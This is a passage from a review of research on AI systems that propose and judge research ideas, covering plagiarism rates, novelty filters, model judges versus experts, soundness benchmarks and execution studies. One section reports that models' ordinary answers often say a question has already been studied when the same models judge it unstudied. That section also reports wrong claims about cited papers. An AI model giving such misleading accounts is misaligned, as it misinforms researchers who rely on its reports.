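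People told to look for copying will find more of it than ordinary reviewers do, so the 24% is not comparable with rates from peer review. Human researchers also reuse methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared 1,136 human papers on automated research with the same number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model. The human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the model's proposals did. Research groups often publish continuations of their own work, which raises the human figure, so the difference doesn't show that the model's proposals are more original.

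It is unclear whether elaborate multi-step systems copy less than the ones Gupta and Pruthi tested. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated one proposal from each of five such systems. The best two averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, but nobody searched for the proposals' sources, which is how Gupta and Pruthi's experts found the copying.

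### Filters that reject new ideas

Many automated research systems now use a novelty check to decide which ideas to pursue. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested how often seven existing checks pass old ideas or reject new ones. They had a model rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four proposals, disguised to different degrees, for a total of 380. Each check received a proposal along with up to 20 earlier papers. It should have rejected the proposal if the original paper was among them and passed it otherwise, since the proposal was then new relative to that list.

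Liu and colleagues also assembled 400 model-generated ideas. For each idea, papers published after March 2026 contained at least one of its contributions, and the earlier papers contained none. The table shows five of the existing checks and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues developed.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Rejected after the source was removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
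|---|---|---|---|
| Si, Yang and Hashimoto's filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw's word-matching filter | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check that had labelled all twelve of Beel and colleagues' ideas novel caught every disguised paper in this test. This time it had the advantages of a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a short list that already contained the right paper. It now erred mainly in the opposite direction, rejecting about half the ideas that researchers later carried out.

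ClaimNov divides a proposal into up to four claims, matches each with claims from earlier papers, and has a model use the results to judge the whole proposal. Judging the proposal as a whole helps because good research usually includes some claims that aren't new. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal with a central claim that earlier work appeared to cover, they caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 57% of the ideas that were later realised. CoI-Agent, an existing system, performed about as well as ClaimNov on whole proposals, at roughly four times the cost per verdict.

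The results probably overstate how well the better checks work. Because the lists were fixed, the test barely measured whether a system could find the right paper. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguised proposals, generated the new ideas and acted as the judge.

### Correct judgments and vague answers

A researcher who asks an AI assistant whether a question has been studied usually gets several paragraphs rather than a yes or no. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether those paragraphs agree with the same model's answer when it has to choose yes or no.

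The main test used 40 questions drawn from the highest-rated papers accepted at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. No paper was public before July 2026, by which time the models had already been trained. The models could search only for work available before the submission deadline, and the search excluded the paper that answered the question. Peer reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is good but imperfect evidence that the questions were unstudied.

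For the ordinary answer, a model responded to a researcher who was about to start a project and wanted to know whether anyone had studied the question. In a separate session, the model received the papers it had found, answered yes or no, and gave a probability that the question had been studied. Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer as studied, hedged or open. "Open" required a clear statement that the question was unstudied and a description of earlier work that fitted this. An answer that called the question open but described related work as having done most of it counted as hedged. The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

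*reporting gap = % of separate judgments that the question is unstudied − % of ordinary answers that say so plainly*

| Model | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |

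With only 40 questions, small differences between models could be due to chance, but Astra's gap is far too large for that (95% interval 80 to 98 points). Opus also made the more basic error of judging that 22% of the questions had been studied.

A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% on these questions, so Zyskind also included studied ones. He took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts, such as the method or the outcome, or moved the question to a distant field. He kept an altered question only if searches found no paper answering it. In other pairs, he replaced a real entity in a studied question with an invented one. On a sample of 100 original and altered questions, the six models' separate judgments were 89–99% accurate, with studied and unstudied questions given equal weight. When a question had been studied and the answering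 paper was available, ordinary answers said so plainly 88–100% of the time, so the models weren't hedging about everything.

### The privacy example

One of the 40 questions, in shortened form, was whether a language model can better predict which personal information someone will share in a conversation when given a handful of their past decisions. Asked whether this had been studied, GPT-6 Sol began its ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When it had to choose yes or no, it answered no and put the chance of prior study at 30%.

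Sol cited *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). The system in that paper condenses a person's earlier answers to privacy questions into a short written profile and uses it to predict further answers. Across five datasets, this improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over a model with no information about the person. This gave Sol grounds to say that the broad claim, that past decisions help predict privacy choices, would be "difficult to present as new". But the study covered other privacy settings, including three Pew Research Center surveys, and used much more history than a handful of decisions. After checking the full text, Sol agreed that several key parts differed.

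Zyskind does not name the conference paper behind the question, but it is very probably *CIDER*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026). They asked 169 people to accept or reject nine versions of a disclosure in each of about ten social situations. The versions varied in how much detail they gave and how easily they identified the person. Models predicted someone's choices in a new situation up to 11.41 percentage points more accurately when given that person's decisions from six earlier ones. The general principle was familiar, but the measurement was new. A researcher who read only Sol's opening words could easily have concluded that little was left to measure.

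### The closest paper and the size of the model

Close but incomplete matches of this kind account for much of the hedging. In one experiment, Zyskind gave the models altered questions along with the paper that had answered the original question and three others on the same topic. Replacing the closest match with another paper on the topic reduced hedged answers from 61% to 33% across the six models. In the separate judgments, the questions were called unstudied more than 90% of the time in both conditions.

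Astra's hedging fell from 70% to 18%. Hedging changed much less in Anthropic's three models, possibly because they remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six models, the replacement reduced hedging by 47 points when the model did not remember the missing paper and by 14 points when it did.

An answer counted as hedged here is not necessarily false, and some caution about close work is useful to a researcher. The answers' claims about individual papers give stronger evidence of error. For the 40 conference questions, the models made 43 claims that a cited paper either answered the question or differed from it in only one core part. An independent check found 34 of those claims wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately. Astra was both the independent grader and one of the models tested, but the result was similar without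 its answers, with the other models rejecting 25 of their 28 wrong claims.

Zyskind also gave 22 models of varying ability the same questions and papers. More capable models judged more accurately but had larger reporting gaps, with a correlation of 0.81 between capability and the gap. This is partly arithmetic, because a weak model that mistakes unstudied questions for studied ones starts with a low share of correct judgments, so its gap is small or even negative. But more capable models also gave fewer plain answers, with a correlation of −0.75 on the conference questions. Better memory for papers doesn't explain the pattern, since capability and the gap still had a correlation of 0.78 after Zyskind accounted for memory. Perhaps stronger models find more connections with earlier work and mention them all, but the study did not test this.

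### A template for the answer

Zyskind's correction replaces the model's final wording with a fixed template. The template gives the separate judgment first, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and then presents the other papers as related work. On the conference questions, this raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question unstudied from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgment raised it only to 63%, because the later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

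The scores are high because the judgments were already good and the template copies them into the answer. It also copies mistakes, so with the shared papers Fable and Opus reached only 82% and 85%, having wrongly judged that the remaining questions had been studied.

How much the vague answers harm researchers is uncertain. Zyskind had other models read the ordinary answers and advise on whether to pursue each project. They recommended dropping the project in only one of 240 cases. But in 84% of cases where the answer had not plainly called the question open, they advised explaining what the project would add, compared with 23% where it had. The usual harm in this simulation was therefore extra justification rather than a lost project. The correction reduced the rate of that advice from 70% to 39% with one pair of reader models, but only from 52% to 49% with another. Nobody has yet run the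 experiment with human researchers.

### When the search misses the paper

Systems can still mistake a studied question for an unstudied one when they can't access the paper that answers it. Zyskind gave Astra 40 studied questions without the papers that answered them. Astra judged 92% of the questions studied when it could recall the missing paper from training, but only 21% (3 of 14) when it couldn't. Sonnet did about as badly on questions whose papers it couldn't recall, judging 25% (3 of 12) studied.

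These are small numbers, but they show how much the good results depend on search and memory. In the Spanish plume test, five search tools together missed 45 of 102 relevant articles. Most of Zyskind's questions concern machine learning, where recent papers are usually free online and models were probably trained on many of them. Finding a forgotten paper in another field is harder for an agent. Even specialists can miss an old answer, and some of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems were labelled open after they had been solved.

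### Unstudied is not the same as novel

Many systems have a model grade a question's novelty instead of asking it whether the question has been studied. Zyskind compared the two measures on 40 studied questions and 40 altered, unstudied versions, withholding the papers that answered the originals. The model's stated probability that a question had been studied was higher for a studied question than for an unstudied one 84% of the time. Its novelty grade ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because it mostly reflected how close the supplied papers were to the question.

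Models' novelty grades are also a weak guide to reviewers' judgments. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas with human novelty grades from 1 to 5. Models gave reasons similar to the reviewers', but their grades often differed. According to *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026), the main fault is that models favour the middle of the scale. The paper proposes a predictor that uses the model's internal states, which requires access to the model's weights.

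Zyskind's alternative uses only written output. It averages novelty grades from six models with three further estimates based on the models' stated probabilities, then converts the average into one of five grades using four cut-offs learned from 215 ideas that reviewers had graded. On 277 test ideas, the predictor scored 24.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each grade equal weight. *Think-Probe-Respond* scored between 20.0 and 25.2, depending on the model. Matching it without access to the weights is useful, but both methods scored low, since random guessing would score about 20 if the five grades were equally common.

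Another problem with the benchmark is that current models appear to recognise many of its ideas, which come from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Zyskind's check flagged 72% of the ideas with the highest novelty grade, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. In ordinary answers, the six models called 58% of the top-graded ideas already studied, but only 28% of the bottom-graded ones. The most likely reason is that the best ideas became well-known papers.

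Novelty verdicts can also change with the wording of the request. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six models, the newest of them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which of two ideas was more novel. When the request added that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, a model could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs. The same change improved one model's accuracy and reduced another's, and supplying related papers helped little. A single paper can settle whether a question has been answered, but no comparable evidence can settle whether an idea is novel, because that depends on how much it must differ from earlier work.

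Frontier models can now often establish that a question is unstudied when they have access to the relevant papers, and they can do so just as well for questions that nobody should study. Zyskind made 83 unstudied questions by putting real scientific terms into a fixed sentence template, and sorted them from nonsense to plausible by how often the terms appear together in published papers. In separate judgments, the models correctly classified 98–100% of the questions as unstudied, with no real difference between the groups. Their ordinary answers, however, implied that earlier work had at least partly answered 19% of the plausible questions but only 1% of the nonsense ones. An agent that chose the questions its assistant most clearly described as open would therefore tend to favour the nonsense ones.

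## How models' ratings of novelty and value compare with experts'

Systems that propose research usually produce far more ideas than anyone could carry out, so many use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares ideas, to choose among them. Researchers check a judge by comparing its choices with those of experts. The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge, given two ideas, picks the one the experts picked. Guessing gives 50%, but no judge can be expected to reach 100%, because experts often disagree with one another.

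### How far experts agree

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, estimated how often reviewers disagree, using reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. For pairs of submissions to the same conference, they compared the scores given by one reviewer of each, then repeated the comparison with another reviewer of each. The same submission scored higher in both comparisons 61% of the time. The two scores in each comparison came from different people, so part of the disagreement reflects how lenient or harsh the reviewers were rather than different opinions of the papers.

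Disagreement on this scale limits how well any judge can do. Suppose one of two ideas really is better, and each expert picks it with probability *p*, independently of the other. The experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*agreement = p² + (1 − p)²*

Agreement of 61% corresponds to a *p* of about 73%, so a judge that always picked the better idea would match a single expert's choice only about 73% of the time.

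Experts seem to have agreed even less in *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between research proposals without knowing which AI systems had written them. When at least two experts compared the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, 56.5% on significance, 54.4% on novelty and 53.8% on feasibility. But the study also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6 for each of these. Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. On a two-way choice, an alpha of 0.6 would mean that experts agreed about 80% of the time. The discrepancy may arise because the two measures treat ties differently.

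In several smaller studies, model judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. *IdeaScientist* (2026), *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) measure agreement by the correlation between ratings. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) measures it by how often two verdicts on a pair of ideas matched, counting a tie as a verdict.

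| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement of judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IdeaScientist* | Quality of 50 proposals | 0.56 | 0.51–0.59 (three best judges) |
| *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* | Novelty of 20 ideas | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* | Novelty of 98 ideas | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Pairs of ideas (150 in all) | 44% | 64–65% |

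These results are encouraging, but some of them overstate how well the judges agree with experts. *IdeaScientist* compares each judge with the average of two experts, which removes some of the experts' quirks. A third expert who agreed with the other two as well as they agreed with each other would have correlated at about 0.63 with their average, slightly above the best judges. The samples are also small. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, the 95% interval for the difference between the judge and the human reference runs from −0.30 to +0.25, so the judge could be much worse than an expert or clearly better. The researchers had also used the same 98 ideas to choose the judge's settings.

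### Novelty ratings for bare questions

The question, method and plan in a full proposal can each sway a reviewer. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) isolates the question. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, compares questions written by models with questions pursued in published papers.

Papers rarely state their question in a convenient form, so the researchers had to reconstruct it. They began with about 200,000 computer-science papers from January 2025 to April 2026, kept the most-cited tenth in each subfield, and dropped those not published in a journal or at a conference. For each remaining paper, a language model identified the earlier works that had inspired or competed with it. Other models extracted the paper's contributions and the gaps in the earlier works that those contributions addressed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then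 turned the gaps and contributions into questions, producing 1,434 reference questions from 746 papers. Human checkers looked at 50 of the questions and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question.

Six models each received only the earlier works and wrote five questions for each set. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. A trivial follow-up that any reader might suggest got 0 for non-obviousness, and an angle that the earlier works don't hint at got 3. On each measure, the highest score among a model's five questions was compared with the reference question's score.

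When the judges scored questions one at a time, ties were common, and both judges put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ahead of the reference on non-obviousness in 27.2% of cases. That share rose to 49.1% when they saw the reference and the five model questions together. The researchers then asked two experts to compare the reference with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases, without telling them which was which.

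| | Reference question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

In one case, the earlier work was the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.5's question was how to change AlphaZero's inputs and scoring so that it could learn shogi under a particular rule about kings that reach the far side of the board. The reference question was how to use tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, to train language models with feedback on each step of their reasoning. Both experts chose the reference question, but both judges chose the one about shogi.

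Two experts and 50 pairs are not much evidence. The first expert's preference is too strong to attribute to chance, but the second chose the reference 28 times and GPT-5.5's question 19 times, which could easily happen by chance. The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs, but because both tended to choose the reference, they would have agreed on about 49% even if their choices on individual pairs were unrelated. They therefore agreed only slightly on which pairs were exceptions to that general preference.

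The best-of-five rule may account for much of the judges' preference. If all six questions in a set were equally good and a judge's scores differed only by chance, one of the model's five would score highest five times out of six, ignoring ties. That is 83% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's 82%. The experts' preference is harder to explain this way, since choosing the best of five should, if anything, have helped GPT-5.5.

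The reference questions had other advantages, however. They came from highly cited papers, so they were among the field's most successful questions, and GPT-5.5's questions could be rated below them and still be as good as an average researcher's. Gemini also had access to the papers' solutions when it wrote the reference questions, and some of the questions contain part of the solution. A question that includes a clever method tends to look less obvious than one that leaves the method open.

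### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, each about a small change to one paper rather than a direction for research. Sinhahajari and colleagues call a question source-bound if it depends on a particular paper's method, data, results or setting. The shogi question is source-bound, because its answer would matter mainly to people working on AlphaZero.

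They first tried to detect narrowness by measuring how similar each question's text was to the earlier papers, expecting narrow questions to be closer. They found the opposite. With a single earlier paper, the reference questions had an average similarity of 0.61, while the models' averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.60. A second embedding model also placed the reference questions closest. Embeddings mostly capture shared subjects and vocabulary, so a question about an obscure detail can look distant from a paper even if it is of no interest outside that paper. Software that treats distance between embeddings as a sign of novelty would therefore have wrongly favoured the models' questions over the references.

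Asking the judges directly how source-bound each question was, on a scale from 0 to 3, worked better. This time, the comparison with the reference used the model's least source-bound question. Even with that advantage, GPT-5.5's question was less source-bound than the reference in only 4.3% of cases and more source-bound in 71.7%. The same two judges had rated GPT-5.5's questions highly for novelty, so they could recognise narrowness but did not lower their novelty scores because of it.

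Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that narrowness largely explains the experts' choices, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In 72–76% of pairs, the question that the judges considered less source-bound was also the one that the first expert considered less obvious. For the second expert, the figure was only 46–50%. Because the judges and experts all tended to choose the reference, the judges would agree by chance with the first expert in about 66–71% of pairs and with the second in about 48–53%.

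The instructions may also have caused some of the narrowness. They required the models to base every question on a gap in the supplied papers and not to introduce outside themes, which would have discouraged a model from moving from board games to language models. The researchers relaxed the instructions and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new questions. The average source-boundedness score of its questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the reference questions. On 50 new pairs, the two experts still found the reference less obvious in 62% and 56% of cases. The judges were less one-sided than before. Gemini chose the new questions in 50% of cases and the references in 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split.

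Broader questions also received lower novelty scores. Gemini's average originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90, and its average non-obviousness score fell from 1.81 to 1.46. A research agent that generates many questions and keeps those with the highest novelty scores could therefore end up with the narrow ones.

### What thousands of scientists thought of AI hypotheses

Sternlicht and colleagues point out that most large tests of novelty judges have used ideas that people wrote, and that tests with AI-written ideas have usually been small. Bao and colleagues ran a much larger test with AI-written ideas. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and used a model to extract the puzzle each preprint addressed and its background. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses about these puzzles without seeing the authors' own. Each author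 received five AI hypotheses about their puzzle and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt them.

In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. That is only about one scientist for every 18 preprints, but those who replied resembled those who didn't in age, productivity, citations and previous use of AI.

Three models rated the same hypotheses using the scientists' instructions and scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering, performed best. All three models gave mostly moderately high scores, and telling them to use the extremes of the scale barely helped.

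The results also depended on how the researchers obtained a judge's choice. When they compared the scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash had given to two hypotheses separately, it picked the more novel one only 30% of the time. The judge often gave nearly identical scores, and ties probably counted as errors, which may explain why this result is much worse than guessing. When they asked it directly which hypothesis was more novel, it was right 53% of the time, and o4-mini Deep Research was right 61% of the time. However, the direct answers could change when the researchers reworded the request without changing its meaning.

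These judges were old by the time the study came out in 2026. *Distill, Debate, Discover* used the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which may partly explain its better results, though it also used different ideas and experts.

Bao and colleagues then trained a judge on the scientists' ratings. They used a reward model, which gives each idea a score *s* and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

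*chance that a scientist rates A above B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))*

Training raises the score of the idea the scientist preferred and lowers the other's, with a larger target gap when the scientist's ratings were further apart. The researchers started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. On new pairs in biology, the trained version reached 69% accuracy for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. A version for the social sciences reached 64%, 62% and 67% on the same three measures.

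These figures are above the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but they don't show that the model judges ideas better than another scientist would. In the training data, the same person rated both hypotheses in a pair, whereas the conference figure compares scores from different people. A fairer comparison would have had a second scientist rate the same hypotheses, but nobody did this. Still, the result shows that a small model can learn some of what experts like from a few thousand experts' ratings.

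Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for quality ratings. An increase of 0.2 in text similarity, on a scale up to 1, raised their willingness nearly as much as an extra point for the probability of being true. An extra point for probability, in turn, raised willingness about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty. Scientists also rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Some of this is reasonable, since a scientist who has worked on an idea knows whether it is plausible. But a model trained on such ratings to judge ideas may also learn to mark down unfamiliar ones, which are likely to include important problems that a field has overlooked.

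Scientists propose few null hypotheses, which hold that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. All 26 models proposed even fewer, including those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think the likely cause is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. If so, an agent looking for neglected questions would tend to overlook null hypotheses for the same reason people have.

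The survey doesn't test how well models choose problems. Every hypothesis concerned a puzzle the author had already decided to work on, and nobody rated whether the puzzle was worth solving.

### Filtering out unsound proposals

A more modest task for a research agent is to judge whether a proposed experiment could answer its question at all. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. Each proposal kept the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but left out its results. A proposal counted as sound if reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and as unsound if the average was 2 or lower. The researchers excluded papers with averages between 2 and 3 and papers on which reviewers disagreed strongly.

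With a standard prompt, 12 models passed 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a strict prompt to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong, they passed 19.9% of the unsound proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones.

How useful such a filter is depends on how common sound proposals are. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, 10 of them sound. With the standard prompt, the filter would pass 9.2 sound proposals and 66.6 unsound ones, so 12.1% of those that pass would be sound. With the strict prompt, it would pass 3.6 sound proposals and 17.9 unsound ones, raising the share to 16.8%. The table adds three results for individual models.

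| Filter | Sound proposals passed (of 10) | Unsound proposals passed (of 90) | Sound share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard prompt | 9.2 | 66.6 | 12.1% |
| Average, strict prompt | 3.6 | 17.9 | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 7.5 | 31.9 | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 6.6 | 25.0 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, strict prompt | 1.7 | 4.0 | 29.8% |

A pass from the average filter is only weak evidence that a proposal is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1.24 with the standard prompt and 1.82 with the strict one. The best individual models do better, but Qwen reaches its 29.8% while rejecting more than eight in ten sound proposals. The choice of prompt also matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 was among the better filters with the standard prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

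The original reviewers had seen the results, so a model could be right about a plan and still disagree with them. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same information as the models. With the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals these experts judged unsound, and with the strict prompt they passed 15.0%. If 10 in every 100 proposals were sound, about 13.5% of those passed would be sound with the standard prompt and 19.4% with the strict one, only slightly better than before. Only one expert judged each proposal, so this check is also somewhat noisy.

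A system that searched the literature before scoring proposals still passed 65.7% of the unsound ones at its most balanced setting. But the models can recognise gross errors. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It evidently has more trouble with the subtler flaws that reviewers find in real submissions.

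A proposal's soundness is separate from its importance. A plan to count the commas in a library's books could be sound but trivial, and an important question may begin with a badly designed experiment that somebody can fix. Ho and colleagues make the same distinction and state that their benchmark does not measure novelty or eventual impact. Even a perfect soundness filter would remove only proposals that can't answer their question, so the agent would still have to decide which answers are worth having.

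### The few ratings of importance

Much of this research did not ask experts about importance. Experts rated non-obviousness in RQ-Bench and soundness in SoundnessBench. Bao and colleagues' survey came closest to measuring importance by asking scientists whether they would adopt a hypothesis, but a scientist may decline to adopt an important idea because it lies outside their field or would take too long.

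*Ideation Arena* asked experts which of two proposals addressed a problem of greater importance or potential impact, as opposed to a trivial or marginal improvement. The experts also compared the proposals on novelty, feasibility, specificity (how much technical detail a proposal gives) and overall quality (which proposal they would rather spend time and resources on). The table shows how well 14 model judges reproduced these choices.

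| What the experts compared | Best judge | Worst judge | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 72.6% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Novelty | 68.5% | 60.0% | 51.3% |
| Significance | 65.7% | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Feasibility | 64.6% | 54.9% | 51.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge on all four criteria, scoring 72.56% on overall quality. Guessing scores slightly more than 50% because a tie between the experts' choices earns half a point. The judges did only slightly better than guessing on significance.

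Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot reliably reproduce expert preferences. How far the judges fall short depends on how consistent the experts were, which is uncertain. If experts agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality, then by the formula given earlier, even a perfect judge would score only about 68% on single votes. The best judge scored higher than that, so the study probably measured expert agreement and judge accuracy in different ways. If experts instead agreed about 80% of the time, as the alpha suggests, a perfect judge could reach about 89%, and the best judge would be well below that.

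It is also unclear how well the significance ratings measure significance in particular. Across the 24 systems that wrote the proposals, the scores for all five qualities had correlations above 0.95 with one another. Systems that write more feasible and detailed proposals may also choose more important problems, or the experts may have let a general impression of each proposal influence every answer. The experts called ties most often on significance, in 19.2% of comparisons, which suggests that they found it the hardest quality to compare proposals on.

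When two systems were of similar strength, experts also chose the longer proposal as more significant 55.6% of the time, and the judges did so 62.0% of the time. The judges favored length more on significance than on any of the other four qualities, although a longer description doesn't make a problem more important.

The proposals were also an easier test than a list of research gaps would be. For each comparison, the systems received the titles and abstracts of works cited by a published paper that had itself been cited at least ten times. Other researchers had already found something worth pursuing in that literature, so the judges seldom had to tell an important problem from a worthless one.

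*Distill, Debate, Discover* gives another reason to treat significance separately. Its two model judges agreed on at least 83.1% of comparisons for novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, but on only 68.9–72.5% for significance and clarity. When the researchers reversed the order of the two ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on significance and clarity only 72–76% of the time, so some of its verdicts must have been wrong.

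In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two annotators compared ideas by their likely impact, and a specialised judge that predicts citation impact agreed with them in 46 of 60 comparisons (76.7%). That is a good result for a small sample, but it excludes ties, and the annotators' judgements were also guesses about impact.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied a related quality, how broadly an idea would apply. Student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals, some with AI help, and human reviewers and four models scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the reviewers' average than a typical single reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 points against 0.57. But its scores correlated less strongly with that average, at 0.42 against 0.58 for a single reviewer. A judge can keep its errors small by scoring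 every proposal near the average, but such scores don't help anyone choose between proposals.

GPT-4.1 also scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average than the others, while the human reviewers scored the two groups equally. The difference between the model and the reviewers was largest for broad applicability. This difference may be a fluke, because overall it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) and the two groups of teams mostly worked on different questions. If it is real, a research agent that uses a model to assess its own proposals would tend to overrate how widely they apply.

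## What happens when proposed research is carried out

A research proposal can fail in ways that its reviewers do not foresee. The method may not beat a simpler one, a dataset it needs may not exist, or the experiments may cost far more than expected. Carrying out the project is therefore a better test than rating its description, although a good result doesn't show that the question was important. A failed experiment can also be valuable if many people had expected it to succeed.

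### The same ideas before and after the work

Two studies at Stanford University followed one set of ideas from proposal to finished project. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas, review them or do both. All the ideas were about prompting (how to word and organise requests to a language model) because such projects need little computing power. Forty-nine researchers each picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and wrote a proposal. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered the same topics. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them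 without knowing which came from the agent.

The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in all three of the study's main statistical tests. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement, at 5.19 against 4.55, but that difference was significant in only two of the tests. Overall scores were nearly equal, at 4.85 and 4.68.

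The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on, which is close to their median. The scores were also an unreliable basis for choosing projects. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so the reviewers seem to have given little weight to practicality.

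In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 other researchers carry out one idea each, 24 from the model and 19 from the experts. Each participant was randomly assigned an idea within their preferred topics, without being told its source. Participants had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, scored the finished work.

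| Score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before | After | Change | Experts' ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

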